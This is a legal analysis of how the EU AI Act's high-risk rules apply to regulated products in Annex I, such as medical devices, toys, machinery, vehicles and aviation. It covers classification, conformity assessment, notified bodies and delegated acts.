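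Most medical AI is high-risk under Article 6(1). According to Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need a notified body, and only a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as certain class I devices, may avoid the high-risk classification. That group includes very little software, as Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in class I, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

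### How a change to Rule 11 would change the result

Suppose Parliament and the Council amended Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation so that software assisting a radiologist fell into class I. The company could then certify the software itself, without a third-party assessment. Because Article 6(1) covers only products that require such an assessment, the software would no longer be high-risk under that provision, even though the AI Act had not changed.

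The Commission can sometimes make such a change without a new law. Article 51 of the Medical Devices Regulation allows it to use implementing acts to decide how the classification rules apply to a group of devices, or to reclassify the group for public health reasons. In 2022 it used this article to put brain-stimulation equipment without a medical purpose into class III. The Commission cannot amend Annex I of the AI Act, but it can move some products into or out of the high-risk class through device law.

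A change to Rule 11 is in fact under negotiation. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which includes a new version of the rule. A Commission official gave the aims as matching the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoiding unnecessarily high classes, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Under the new text, software for diagnosis, treatment and similar purposes would start in class I, but with these exceptions:

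- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a critical one.
- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, drives clinical management in a serious one, or merely informs it in a critical or serious one.

Cancer is at least a serious condition and often a critical one. Even if the tumour software only informs the radiologist's decisions, it would be in class IIa, so it would still need a notified body and be high-risk.

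The new default of class I should therefore change little in practice. Existing guidance from the national device authorities already classifies software in almost the same way. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes to the classification rules modest and expects nearly all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. Software that only informs or drives the management of minor conditions, such as an app that helps a pharmacist choose a cream for mild eczema, is the most likely to drop to class I, but the class IIa exception for non-serious situations could cover it too. If the app did drop to class I, it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

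The proposal would also amend the AI Act by moving both device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Parliament sought the same move in the AI Omnibus negotiations but failed to get it. The move would not affect whether the tumour software is high-risk, since Article 6(1) covers both sections, but it would change how the requirements come to apply to the manufacturer.

The reform is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies. The association, whose members have a commercial interest in outside assessments, warns that this position would lead to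 fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI.

### Products whose makers can avoid a notified body

For some products, it is unclear whether the sectoral act "requires" a third-party assessment. Under the toy, radio and machinery rules, the manufacturer of certain products may certify them itself, but only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.

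Manufacturers can reasonably argue that the AI in a toy is not high-risk if the toymaker follows the standards. Article 6(1) refers to a product that is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, and such a toymaker can lawfully sell its toy without one.

The European Commission takes the opposite view in its draft guidelines, arguing that a manufacturer may choose its assessment procedure but not its risk class. In its view, the class depends on whether the legislators considered the product risky enough for closer scrutiny, either by a notified body or through what the Commission calls an equivalent mechanism, meaning self-assessment with compulsory standards. The Commission relies on recital 15 of the new toy safety regulation, under which a manufacturer's choice to opt out of an outside assessment should not affect the high-risk classification. Its reading also avoids the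 odd result of two identical toys having a different status because their makers followed different procedures.

The weak point of this interpretation is that Article 6(1) does not mention equivalent mechanisms. A recital in a law on toys is also thin support for a rule that covers machinery and radio equipment.

Under recital 20 of the AI Omnibus, high-risk status does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the sectoral act lets the manufacturer assess its own product by relying on harmonised standards, it can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. The amended Article 43(3) makes this binding. The recital does not expressly settle how to classify these products, but there would be little reason to preserve self-assessment for high-risk products if having that option meant that a product was not high-risk. The Omnibus therefore supports the Commission's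 reading, at least for Section A.

In practice, a manufacturer in this position should treat its AI as high-risk and then check whether it can still avoid a notified body. Under Article 43(3), it can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those standards are still in development, so no manufacturer can yet meet the condition by following them. If they are not ready by August 2028, and the Commission has not adopted specifications in their place, some manufacturers that have always certified their own products may need a notified body. Under the same article, however, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because a product contains high-risk AI. It is unclear how the two rules fit together when there are no standards to apply.

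National authorities will probably follow the Commission's draft guidelines on this question until the Court of Justice rules on it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects authorities to follow the guidelines in general.

### When a listed act is repealed and replaced: toys

Entry A2 of Annex I still lists the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, although the EU has adopted its successor, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509. The new regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030, when it repeals the directive. EduVerse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* describes the directive as the operative law until 31 July 2030. Toys that manufacturers put on the market before 1 August 2030 may stay on sale if they comply with the directive.

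Annex I needs no amendment when the directive is repealed, because entry A2 will then refer to the new regulation, just as point (bb) of Article 5 should follow the recast directive on child sexual abuse. Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) contains a table matching old provisions to new ones. The table is of little use here because Annex I cites the whole directive, but it is essential where another law cites a particular article.

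The AI Act's high-risk rules for products start two years before the new toy rules, so the toy law used for classification will change after those two years. To see whether a doll that talks to children using AI needs an outside assessment, the manufacturer would check the current toy directive if the doll goes on sale in 2029, and the new toy regulation if it goes on sale in 2031. In either case, the manufacturer must also decide whether the AI is a safety component. The Commission's draft gives music recommendations in a toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. A conversational system is a harder case, because it might encourage a child to do something dangerous, and the Commission counts serious harm to mental health as harm to health.

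For machinery, by contrast, the legislators updated the reference when they moved the entry to Section B. The old entry named the Machinery Directive of 2006, while the new entry, B21, names the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive from 20 January 2027. Annex I therefore contains both up-to-date and outdated references, and a provider should check whether a listed act is still in force before relying on its text.

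## Duties for products in Section A of Annex I: two laws applied together

From 2 August 2028, if the AI in a Section A product is high-risk, the manufacturer must comply with both the AI Act and the sectoral act. A lift manufacturer must still meet the Lifts Directive's requirements for brakes and cables, and the software that times the doors must also meet the AI Act's requirements. To limit the extra work, the AI Act lets the manufacturer use the same files, procedures and audits for both laws.

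The manufacturer is usually responsible under both laws. Article 25(3) treats a manufacturer that sells a product under its own name as the provider of the product's high-risk safety component, even if another company developed the AI. The manufacturer needs information that only its supplier has. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Since the Omnibus, a company can be fined for failing to do so. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

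### What the AI Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the detailed requirements for the system itself:

- **Article 9:** continuous risk management, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance.
- **Article 10:** training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also check them for bias.
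- **Article 11:** technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale.
- **Article 12:** automatic logs of events while the system runs.
- **Article 13:** instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output.
- **Article 14:** a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and helps them avoid trusting it too readily.
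- **Article 15:** appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data.

Articles 16 to 25 set out the duties of the companies involved. Article 16 lists the provider's duties, and the articles after it give the details. The provider must run a quality management system, keep its documentation for ten years and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must correct or withdraw a system that does not comply, and show that a system complies when authorities ask. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Importers and distributors must check for the CE marking and the declaration of conformity before they sell the system.

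According to recital 37 of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these requirements address risks specific to AI and complement product law without duplicating it. This is true of the requirements on logs and training data, which most product laws barely mention. The requirements on risk management and technical documentation overlap more with product law, and the Omnibus contains several measures to reduce duplication.

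### Combining the paperwork

Under the general rule in Article 8(2), the provider is responsible for the product's full compliance with all applicable product laws, and may build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what the sectoral act already requires. Similarly, Article 9(10) lets a provider combine AI risk management with the risk procedures that another EU law requires, and Article 17(3) does the same for quality management.

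Combining these procedures is optional, so a manufacturer may run a separate quality system for its AI. But Article 11(2) of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires a single set of technical documentation with all the information needed under both laws. A single declaration of conformity also covers both laws.

A provider that combines procedures must still meet every requirement of both laws. The main guidance for medical devices is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the national device authorities and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide to that document, says manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing systems provided that both sets of requirements "remain fully covered".

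Suppose software that looks for tumours misses more of them in patients from one ethnic group. The device maker would record this in its risk file as a missed diagnosis, a danger to health. Under the AI Act, it must also consider whether the software discriminates. It can cover both risks in one entry, but recording only the average rate of missed tumours would not be enough.

Taylor Wessing advises device makers to add the AI duties to the quality system they already run under ISO 13485, the international standard for their industry. This is sensible, because a software update can affect compliance with both laws, and a company with separate systems for each law may assess the update under only one. The Commission must publish guidelines on all three provisions by 1 August 2027.

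### Conformity assessment under Article 43(3)

The provider follows the assessment procedure in the sectoral act, and that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. A lift manufacturer therefore does not need a separate AI assessment, as long as its notified body has the power to check the AI.

The notified body also gains powers that it may not have under the sectoral act. Article 43(3) borrows them from Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies:

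- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
- It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.
- If all other reasonable means have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters.
- It assesses the quality management system, visits the places where the provider develops the AI, and carries out regular audits.

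If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. Retraining could cost far more than correcting a document, so the provider has good reason to discuss its data with the notified body early.

The Omnibus added the assessment of the quality management system. Recital 18 describes this as a technical correction that aligns the assessment with the provider's duties, but it may mean an extra audit for a manufacturer whose sectoral procedure examines only the product.

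Some makers of toys and radio equipment can still certify their own products, but only if the standards or common specifications they apply also cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If there is a standard for every requirement except human oversight, for example, the manufacturer needs a notified body. The quality management standard published in October 2026 does not help with this condition, because quality management comes under Article 17.

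It is unclear who assesses the quality system of a manufacturer that certifies its own product. The points that apply from Annex VII assign this task to a notified body, but a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment merely because the AI is high-risk. The manufacturer can probably assess its own quality system, since self-certification would mean little if a notified body still had to do it. The Commission could settle this in guidelines, though the Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

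### Existing notified bodies and the January 2028 deadline

A notified body normally needs a designation under the AI Act before it can assess AI. Because the member states are behind with these designations, Article 43(3) gives interim powers to bodies that already hold one under a Section A act. They can assess the AI requirements if the original approval procedure established four things that Article 31 of the AI Act also demands:

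- The body is independent of the provider.
- It has no part in designing or selling the systems it assesses.
- It works with professional integrity and competence.
- It has enough staff with knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI.

The last condition is likely to cause the most difficulty, because an authority that approved a lift inspection body ten years ago probably did not ask whether the body's engineers understood machine learning.

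These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but it is unclear whether their interim powers end then. Recital 18 describes the powers as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that is right, they would expire about six months before most product manufacturers must comply, and would help only those who want an early assessment. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the powers, so a body that applies on time could argue that it may continue until the authority decides. This reading fits the binding text better and makes the interim powers more useful. Even so, a manufacturer should ask its notified body when it plans to apply and what will happen to assessments in progress.

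The Omnibus also simplifies applications for designation. Under Article 28(8), a body can apply under both laws at once and go through a single assessment, if the sectoral act provides for such a procedure. A body designated under several Section A acts has to apply only once under the AI Act.

The body uses the codes in Annex XIV to specify which kinds of AI it wants to assess. For software that reads medical scans, the relevant codes are AIP 0111, for AI covered by the Medical Devices Regulation, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. A manufacturer can use these codes to check whether a notified body is competent to assess its product.

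### Products that also appear in Annex III

Some AI systems are high-risk for two reasons. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency may be a medical device that a notified body must assess, and Annex III also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the software were not a regulated product, its provider would assess it internally. When both classifications apply, Article 43(3) now requires the provider to follow the procedure in the Section A act, so a notified body must assess the triage software.

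This rule determines only the assessment procedure. The Annex III classification still has other consequences, such as registration in the EU database. It probably also means an earlier compliance date, because the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, eight months before they apply to products. The Act has no exception for systems in both groups, so the provider of the triage software should plan for the earlier date. The interim powers of notified bodies matter much more to such a provider than to most manufacturers.

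### How Article 2(13) could remove duplicate duties

The provisions on combining paperwork leave every duty in place, but Article 2(13), added in 2026, allows the Commission to limit duties that a Section A act already covers. The article was part of a compromise. According to a negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament had wanted to delete Section A and move its contents to Section B. The final deal moved only machinery.

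A limitation must meet two conditions. First, the sectoral act must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty does. Second, the limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that apply these conditions. The article prescribes no method, but the Commission would need to take roughly these steps:

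1. Choose a type of product and one duty from Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25.
2. Find the rules in the sectoral act that deal with the same matter.
3. Compare the protection that the two laws provide.
4. Limit the AI Act duty only as far as the sectoral rules match or exceed it.
5. Check that the limitation, together with any others, does not weaken protection overall.
6. Specify in the delegated act which systems and duties it covers, how far it limits each duty and on what conditions.

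For medical device makers, it would be easy to justify limiting the AI Act's duty to keep documents for ten years, because the Medical Devices Regulation requires at least the same. Risk management is a harder case, because device law requires a thorough process, but one concerned with the safety and performance of the device. The Commission might be able to stop applying the AI Act's rules to health and safety risks while keeping them for risks to fundamental rights. A limitation on the data requirements in Article 10 would be hardest to justify, because device law has no comparable rules on how to select training data and check them for bias.

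The first condition compares the protection under device law with the protection under the AI Act duty concerned. A duty such as risk management protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so equivalent protection must cover all three. A manufacturer might argue that equivalent protection of health is enough, because the condition uses "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights". Even if that reading were right, the second condition would prevent the Commission from removing protection of fundamental rights that device law does not replace.

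Article 2(13) does not cover conformity assessment, post-market monitoring, incident reporting or the duties of deployers. A manufacturer also cannot decide for itself that its sectoral act is equivalent. Taylor Wessing notes that both laws apply in full until the Commission adopts a limitation. The delegated acts will supplement the AI Act without changing the wording of Articles 9 to 25, so a manufacturer will have to read the Act and the delegated acts together to find out which duties still apply.

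The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If the Commission uses all the time it has, manufacturers may not know their final duties until early 2028, about six months before they have to comply. A manufacturer that waits for the delegated acts could have too little time to collect suitable data or change its product.

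### Who could challenge a finding of equivalence

Device makers are likely to press for broad limitations. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that device law is already rigorous and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". The argument is strong for quality management but weaker for bias in training data.

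Testing companies are likely to resist a generous finding of equivalence. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release for a meeting of EU health ministers, TÜV-Verband warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Removing them would go much further than Article 2(13), but the association could make a similar case against such a finding. MedTech Europe is not neutral either, since its members pay for the assessments.

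Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Parliament, the Council or any member state can also ask the Court of Justice to annul one that fails either condition. Companies and patient groups will find it much harder to bring such a case directly, but they can challenge the act in a dispute before a national court, which can then refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### Cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act

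The legislators have already decided when compliance with another law is enough to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most products with digital elements, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

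The first condition is that the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The second is that the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too. The third is that the declaration of conformity under that act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A general statement that the product is secure is therefore not enough if, for example, an attacker could corrupt its training data.

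The manufacturer of an internet-connected gas boiler with a high-risk AI controller could use this rule, but would still have to show separately that the controller is accurate and robust, because the rule covers only cybersecurity. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

Makers of medical devices cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Devices Regulation. They have to show compliance in another way, although they can reuse the security testing that medical device law requires.

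### Combined duties for the scan-reading software

Software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans is high-risk because medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. The company that sells it cannot avoid this outside assessment by following standards, as some toymakers can. The company does not have to register the software in the AI Act's database unless the software also has a use listed in Annex III.

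NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary by a testing and certification organisation, lists data governance, transparency, human oversight and post-market monitoring as the areas where the AI Act adds requirements for medical AI. The Act adds fairly little to monitoring, because device law already requires manufacturers to follow their products after sale and report serious incidents. For medical devices, the AI Act requires separate incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights law.

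The specialist publisher GMP Publishing points out that the official questions and answers distinguish a "deployer" under the AI Act from a "user" under device law. The hospital is normally the deployer and the radiologist the user, so the company's instructions have to serve both.

The table compares the company's main duties under the two laws, assuming that the Commission has not yet limited any of them under Article 2(13). "MDR" stands for the Medical Devices Regulation.

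| AI Act duty | Medical-device counterpart | What the company can merge | What is additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Risk management system (MDR Annex I, section 3) | The process and the risk file | Risks to fundamental rights; particular attention to children and other vulnerable groups |
| Data (Art. 10) | Clinical evaluation, which tests performance but does not regulate training data (MDR Art. 61) | Some test data and clinical evidence | Origin and representativeness of all datasets; checks for bias |
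| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Technical documentation (MDR Annexes II and III) | Everything; a single file is compulsory | Details of the model, its training and its data |
| Logs (Arts. 12 and 19) | No general equivalent | Use of the logs in monitoring after sale | Automatic logging; keeping logs for at least six months |
| Instructions (Art. 13) | Label and instructions (MDR Annex I, section 23) | One set of instructions | Accuracy metrics, performance for particular patient groups where appropriate, and help with interpreting outputs |
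| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Rules on reducing use errors (MDR Annex I, section 5) | Usability testing | Means to override or stop the software; measures against over-reliance |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Software performance and security (MDR Annex I, section 17) | Performance and security tests | Protection against manipulated training data or scans |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Quality management system (MDR Art. 10(9)) | One system and its audits | Procedures for managing data and complying with the AI Act |
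| Keeping documents (Art. 18) | At least ten years after the last device goes on the market (MDR Art. 10(8)) | One archive | Little beyond the AI documents themselves |
| Conformity assessment (Art. 43(3)) | Assessment by a notified body (MDR Art. 52) | One procedure | Checks on the AI requirements; access to data and, as a last resort, the model |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Arts. 72 and 73) | Post-market surveillance and incident reporting (MDR Arts. 83 to 87) | One monitoring system and plan | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights law |

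## Duties for products in Section B of Annex I: requirements that arrive through sectoral law

AI in a car's emergency brakes or in a factory robot can be high-risk under Article 6(1), just like AI in a lift. But cars and machinery are in Section B of Annex I, so their makers do not have to comply with Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. They have to meet AI requirements only once the Commission or the legislators have written those requirements into the sectoral act or the rules made under it, and until then the high-risk label has very little effect.

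Most Section B acts deal with transport. An authority typically approves each type of car, train or aircraft against detailed technical rules, many of which come from international bodies. The AI Act's model of broad requirements, standards and CE marking fits these sectors poorly. The legislators therefore kept the existing approval systems and arranged for AI requirements to be introduced through them.

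### The few AI Act articles that apply directly

Under Article 2(2), only these provisions of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product:

- **Article 6(1)**, which classifies the system as high-risk.
- **Article 60a**, added in 2026, on testing in real-world conditions.
- **Articles 102 to 109**, which amend the sectoral acts.
- **Articles 110 to 112**, on consumer group actions, systems already on the market and the Commission's reviews of the Act.

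Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes, apply only to the extent that the sectoral act has integrated the high-risk requirements. Without those requirements, the authority running the sandbox would have little to check the system against.

The AI Act's deployer duties, registration requirements and fines do not apply to these products. A haulage company that buys lorries with AI braking therefore has no deployer duties under the Act for that system. If a sectoral act later includes AI requirements, the sector's authorities enforce them with that sector's penalties.

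Article 2(2) does not cover AI that falls outside Article 6(1). A car's voice assistant is not normally a safety component, so the AI Act's transparency rules apply to it directly. The assistant's provider may therefore have more direct duties under the Act than the provider of the software that steers the car.

Read literally, the word "only" in Article 2(2) would mean that even the bans in Article 5 do not apply to AI systems in Section B products. The legislators almost certainly did not mean to let a manufacturer sell a prohibited system because it is also a safety component, and no company should rely on that reading.

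Article 60a is the one practical addition for manufacturers. It lets member states allow companies to test Section B products on real roads, railways or sites, to see whether the AI meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which do not yet bind those companies. The state must adopt a framework for this testing and notify the Commission before using it, and the company must agree a testing plan with the authority.

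Much of Article 60, the general article on real-world testing, carries over, including participants' informed consent and the usual six-month limit. The rule that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions does not carry over, presumably because physical actions such as a car's swerve can't be undone. Testing must also comply with the sectoral act, except where the act's requirements would prevent the testing that Article 60a permits, and authorities will have to work out how far that exception goes.

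### How Articles 102 to 109 work

Each of these articles inserts a similar instruction into one sectoral act. When the Commission adopts certain rules on AI under that act, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15). Most of these instructions cover only AI systems that are safety components.

| AI Act article | Sectoral act (Annex I entry) | Commission rules concerned |
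|---|---|---|
| 102 | Aviation security (B13) | Specifications and approval procedures for security equipment |
| 103 | Agricultural and forestry vehicles (B15) | Functional safety requirements |
| 104 | Two- and three-wheel vehicles (B14) | Functional safety requirements |
| 105 | Marine equipment (B16) | Technical specifications and testing standards |
| 106 | Rail interoperability (B17) | Technical specifications for interoperability |
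| 107 | Approval of motor vehicles (B18) | Updates to the list of approval requirements |
| 108 | Civil aviation (B20) | Airworthiness, air traffic management and drones |
| 109 | General safety of motor vehicles (B19) | Specifications for automated vehicles |

The instruction binds only the Commission. A manufacturer's duties change only when the Commission adopts a rule under the sectoral act, and that rule determines what the new duties are. Manufacturers can find their current duties in the sectoral act and the Commission's rules under it, but the AI Act will not show whether those duties have changed.

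Articles 102 to 109 have applied since 27 July 2026, two years before the high-risk classification of products takes effect. However, they set no deadline and do not oblige the Commission to revise existing rules. For example, the Commission adopted its rules for approving fully automated cars in 2022, before the AI Act, and Article 109 affects them only when the Commission revises them.

The instruction also leaves out the AI Act's rules on providers' quality management systems, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and the duties of deployers. Many sectoral acts have their own rules on some of these subjects, but the Commission does not have to compare them with the AI Act's.

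### Civil aviation

The civil aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, covers aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. Article 108 of the AI Act originally added the instruction to the regulation's parts on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The EU's AI Omnibus extended it to seven more articles, on pilot training organisations and flight simulators, air operations, aerodromes, and air traffic controllers and their training. Recital 44 of the Omnibus calls this a technical correction to ensure that aviation rules "fully" cover the requirements for high-risk AI.

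Entry B20 covers only unmanned aircraft and their parts, so AI that lands a cargo drone can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the same software in an airliner cannot be high-risk through that entry. The instruction to the Commission is wider because it refers to AI safety components without requiring them to be high-risk. Aviation law could therefore impose AI requirements on airliners even though the AI Act does not classify the software as high-risk.

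Suppose a company supplies a camera system that uses machine learning to help pilots find the runway. The company has to satisfy aviation law, usually as a supplier to the aircraft manufacturer that applies for certification. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not bind it today. The aviation rules apply whatever technology the system uses. For large aeroplanes, the certification specifications require any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours.

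This is hard to show for machine learning because the industry's usual software standard calls for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, can set special conditions for a novel design, and these bind the applicant. The applicant may therefore face strict requirements on its training data or testing well before the Commission adopts any general rule on AI.

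EASA is also working on general rules, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, which contains detailed specifications and guidance on the trustworthiness of machine learning. It presented the proposal as a way to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements in aviation, and planned a second to adapt the general framework to particular fields. Such material is soft law, so a company may propose another way to show compliance but has to convince the agency that it works. The legal duty to take the AI requirements into account applies to the Commission when it adopts binding implementing or delegated acts, which EASA normally helps to prepare.

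### How strong a duty is "take into account"?

The Commission must at least examine Articles 8 to 15 before it adopts a relevant rule. If it ignored them completely, Parliament, the Council or a member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul the rule. But the Commission can probably adapt or omit a requirement if it has a good reason connected with the sector.

The EU Court of Justice has accepted such departures even under stronger wording. In a 2016 case involving the Dutch telecoms company KPN, a regulator had to take the "utmost account" of a Commission recommendation. The Court held that the regulator had to follow the recommendation as a rule, but could depart from it if it gave reasons. The case is only a rough guide because it concerned a non-binding text and a national authority, but "take into account" alone probably leaves the Commission at least as much freedom.

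The aviation regulation supports the same reading. When the Commission makes airworthiness rules, it must "ensure compliance" with the regulation's own essential requirements but only has to take the AI requirements into account. The legislators evidently could have imposed a stricter duty for the AI requirements if they had wanted to.

The recitals give some support to a stronger reading, but they cannot turn a duty to consider requirements into a duty to adopt them. Recital 27 of the Omnibus says that Section B acts "will, in due course, incorporate" requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so an aviation rule on AI that omitted human oversight, for instance, would need a convincing explanation. But recital 44 says the Commission should respect the specific features of aviation and not interfere with its existing authorities and procedures.

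The lack of a deadline may matter more than the wording. A court can review a rule the Commission has adopted, but without a deadline it would be difficult to argue that the Commission had broken the law by not yet revising an old one.

### Machinery: a duty to write the requirements into sectoral law

The AI Omnibus gave the Commission much firmer instructions for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. Its recitals justify the move by possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, and by the need for simpler rules. Machinery is unusual in Section B because the Machinery Regulation follows the same model as the Section A acts, with essential requirements, standards and CE marking.

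The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already contains some rules on AI. Machines that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for their safety functions need an outside assessment. Under the health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III, such machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct them at all times. The annex has no general rules on training data quality or bias.

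The Omnibus therefore requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. Those requirements must "reflect" the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and also of four other articles:

- **Article 17**, on quality management.
- **Article 19**, on keeping logs.
- **Article 72**, on monitoring after sale.
- **Article 73**, on reporting serious incidents.

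The Commission's acts on machinery must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. They need not copy the AI Act's wording, and the word "relevant" gives the Commission some choice, but it could not lawfully leave out data quality altogether merely because machinery law has never covered it. In aviation, by contrast, the Commission decides when to make rules and only has to consider the AI requirements when it does.

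It is harder to say how far the new requirements can protect fundamental rights, because the Commission's power is to add "health and safety requirements", while Articles 8 to 15 also cover discrimination. Often this difference in scope will not matter. If a robot's camera detects people with dark skin less reliably, the bias is a physical danger as well as discrimination. A machine that treated people unfairly without endangering them would fit less obviously under Annex III, though such cases are probably rare.

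The list of articles for sectoral law to reflect leaves out Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. The AI Act will therefore not require a factory that uses an AI-controlled robot to monitor how the robot performs or to assign trained people to oversee it. The factory must still follow EU and national workplace safety law, which requires employers to provide safe equipment and train workers to use it.

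### Interim standards and the risk of a late act

Machinery makers will need standards for the new requirements, and these may not be ready in time. Until there are standards or common specifications for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those under the AI Act. A machine that complies with the relevant ones is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The quality management standard published in October 2026 could help once its reference appears in the Official Journal, because the delegated acts must reflect Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management.

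These interim rules cover late standards but not late delegated acts, because a presumption of conformity helps only if there are requirements to conform to. If the Commission missed the deadline, Articles 8 to 15 would not apply directly, because machinery is no longer in Section A. Machinery makers would still have to meet the existing rules on self-evolving behaviour and general safety, but there would be a gap on data quality and incident reporting until the acts were in place.

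Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but this is slow. Sweden brought such a case after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. The EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had acted unlawfully, but the Commission adopted the criteria only in 2017.

The timetable for machinery is also tighter than it looks, because Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the acts by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers would then see the final text only a few months before it applied, so they should work from the AI Act's own articles in the meantime.

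A manufacturer with a robot already on sale should also check the delegated acts for transitional rules. The AI Act's grace period for older systems limits when "this Regulation" (the AI Act) applies, so it does not clearly protect manufacturers from new requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices may follow machinery into Section B under the device reform that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. According to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the reform responds to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings from the whole reform, not just the AI change, at €3.3 billion a year.

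Parliament tried to move the device regulations to Section B sooner, through the AI Omnibus. Medical Device Network reports that Parliament voted for the change by a large majority on 26 March 2026, and quotes a specialist who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". In the May deal with the Council, however, the regulations stayed in Section A, and Parliament obtained only the power in Article 2(13) to limit duplicate duties. According to Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, the AI Act's requirements now apply directly to developers, whereas under Section B they would have become part of the general safety and performance requirements in device law.

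Device makers want a single set of rules. BVMed, the German medical technology association, argues in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) that device law is already comprehensive and should take priority. It says legislators should add only the AI requirements that device law does not yet cover. It warns that safe products could otherwise disappear from the market because the system for assessing them does not work.

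Olbrechts (2026), writing for MedTech Europe, makes a similar case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A maker of software that detects cancer in tissue samples already has to prove that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer, and that assessors can judge AI risks properly only in their clinical context.

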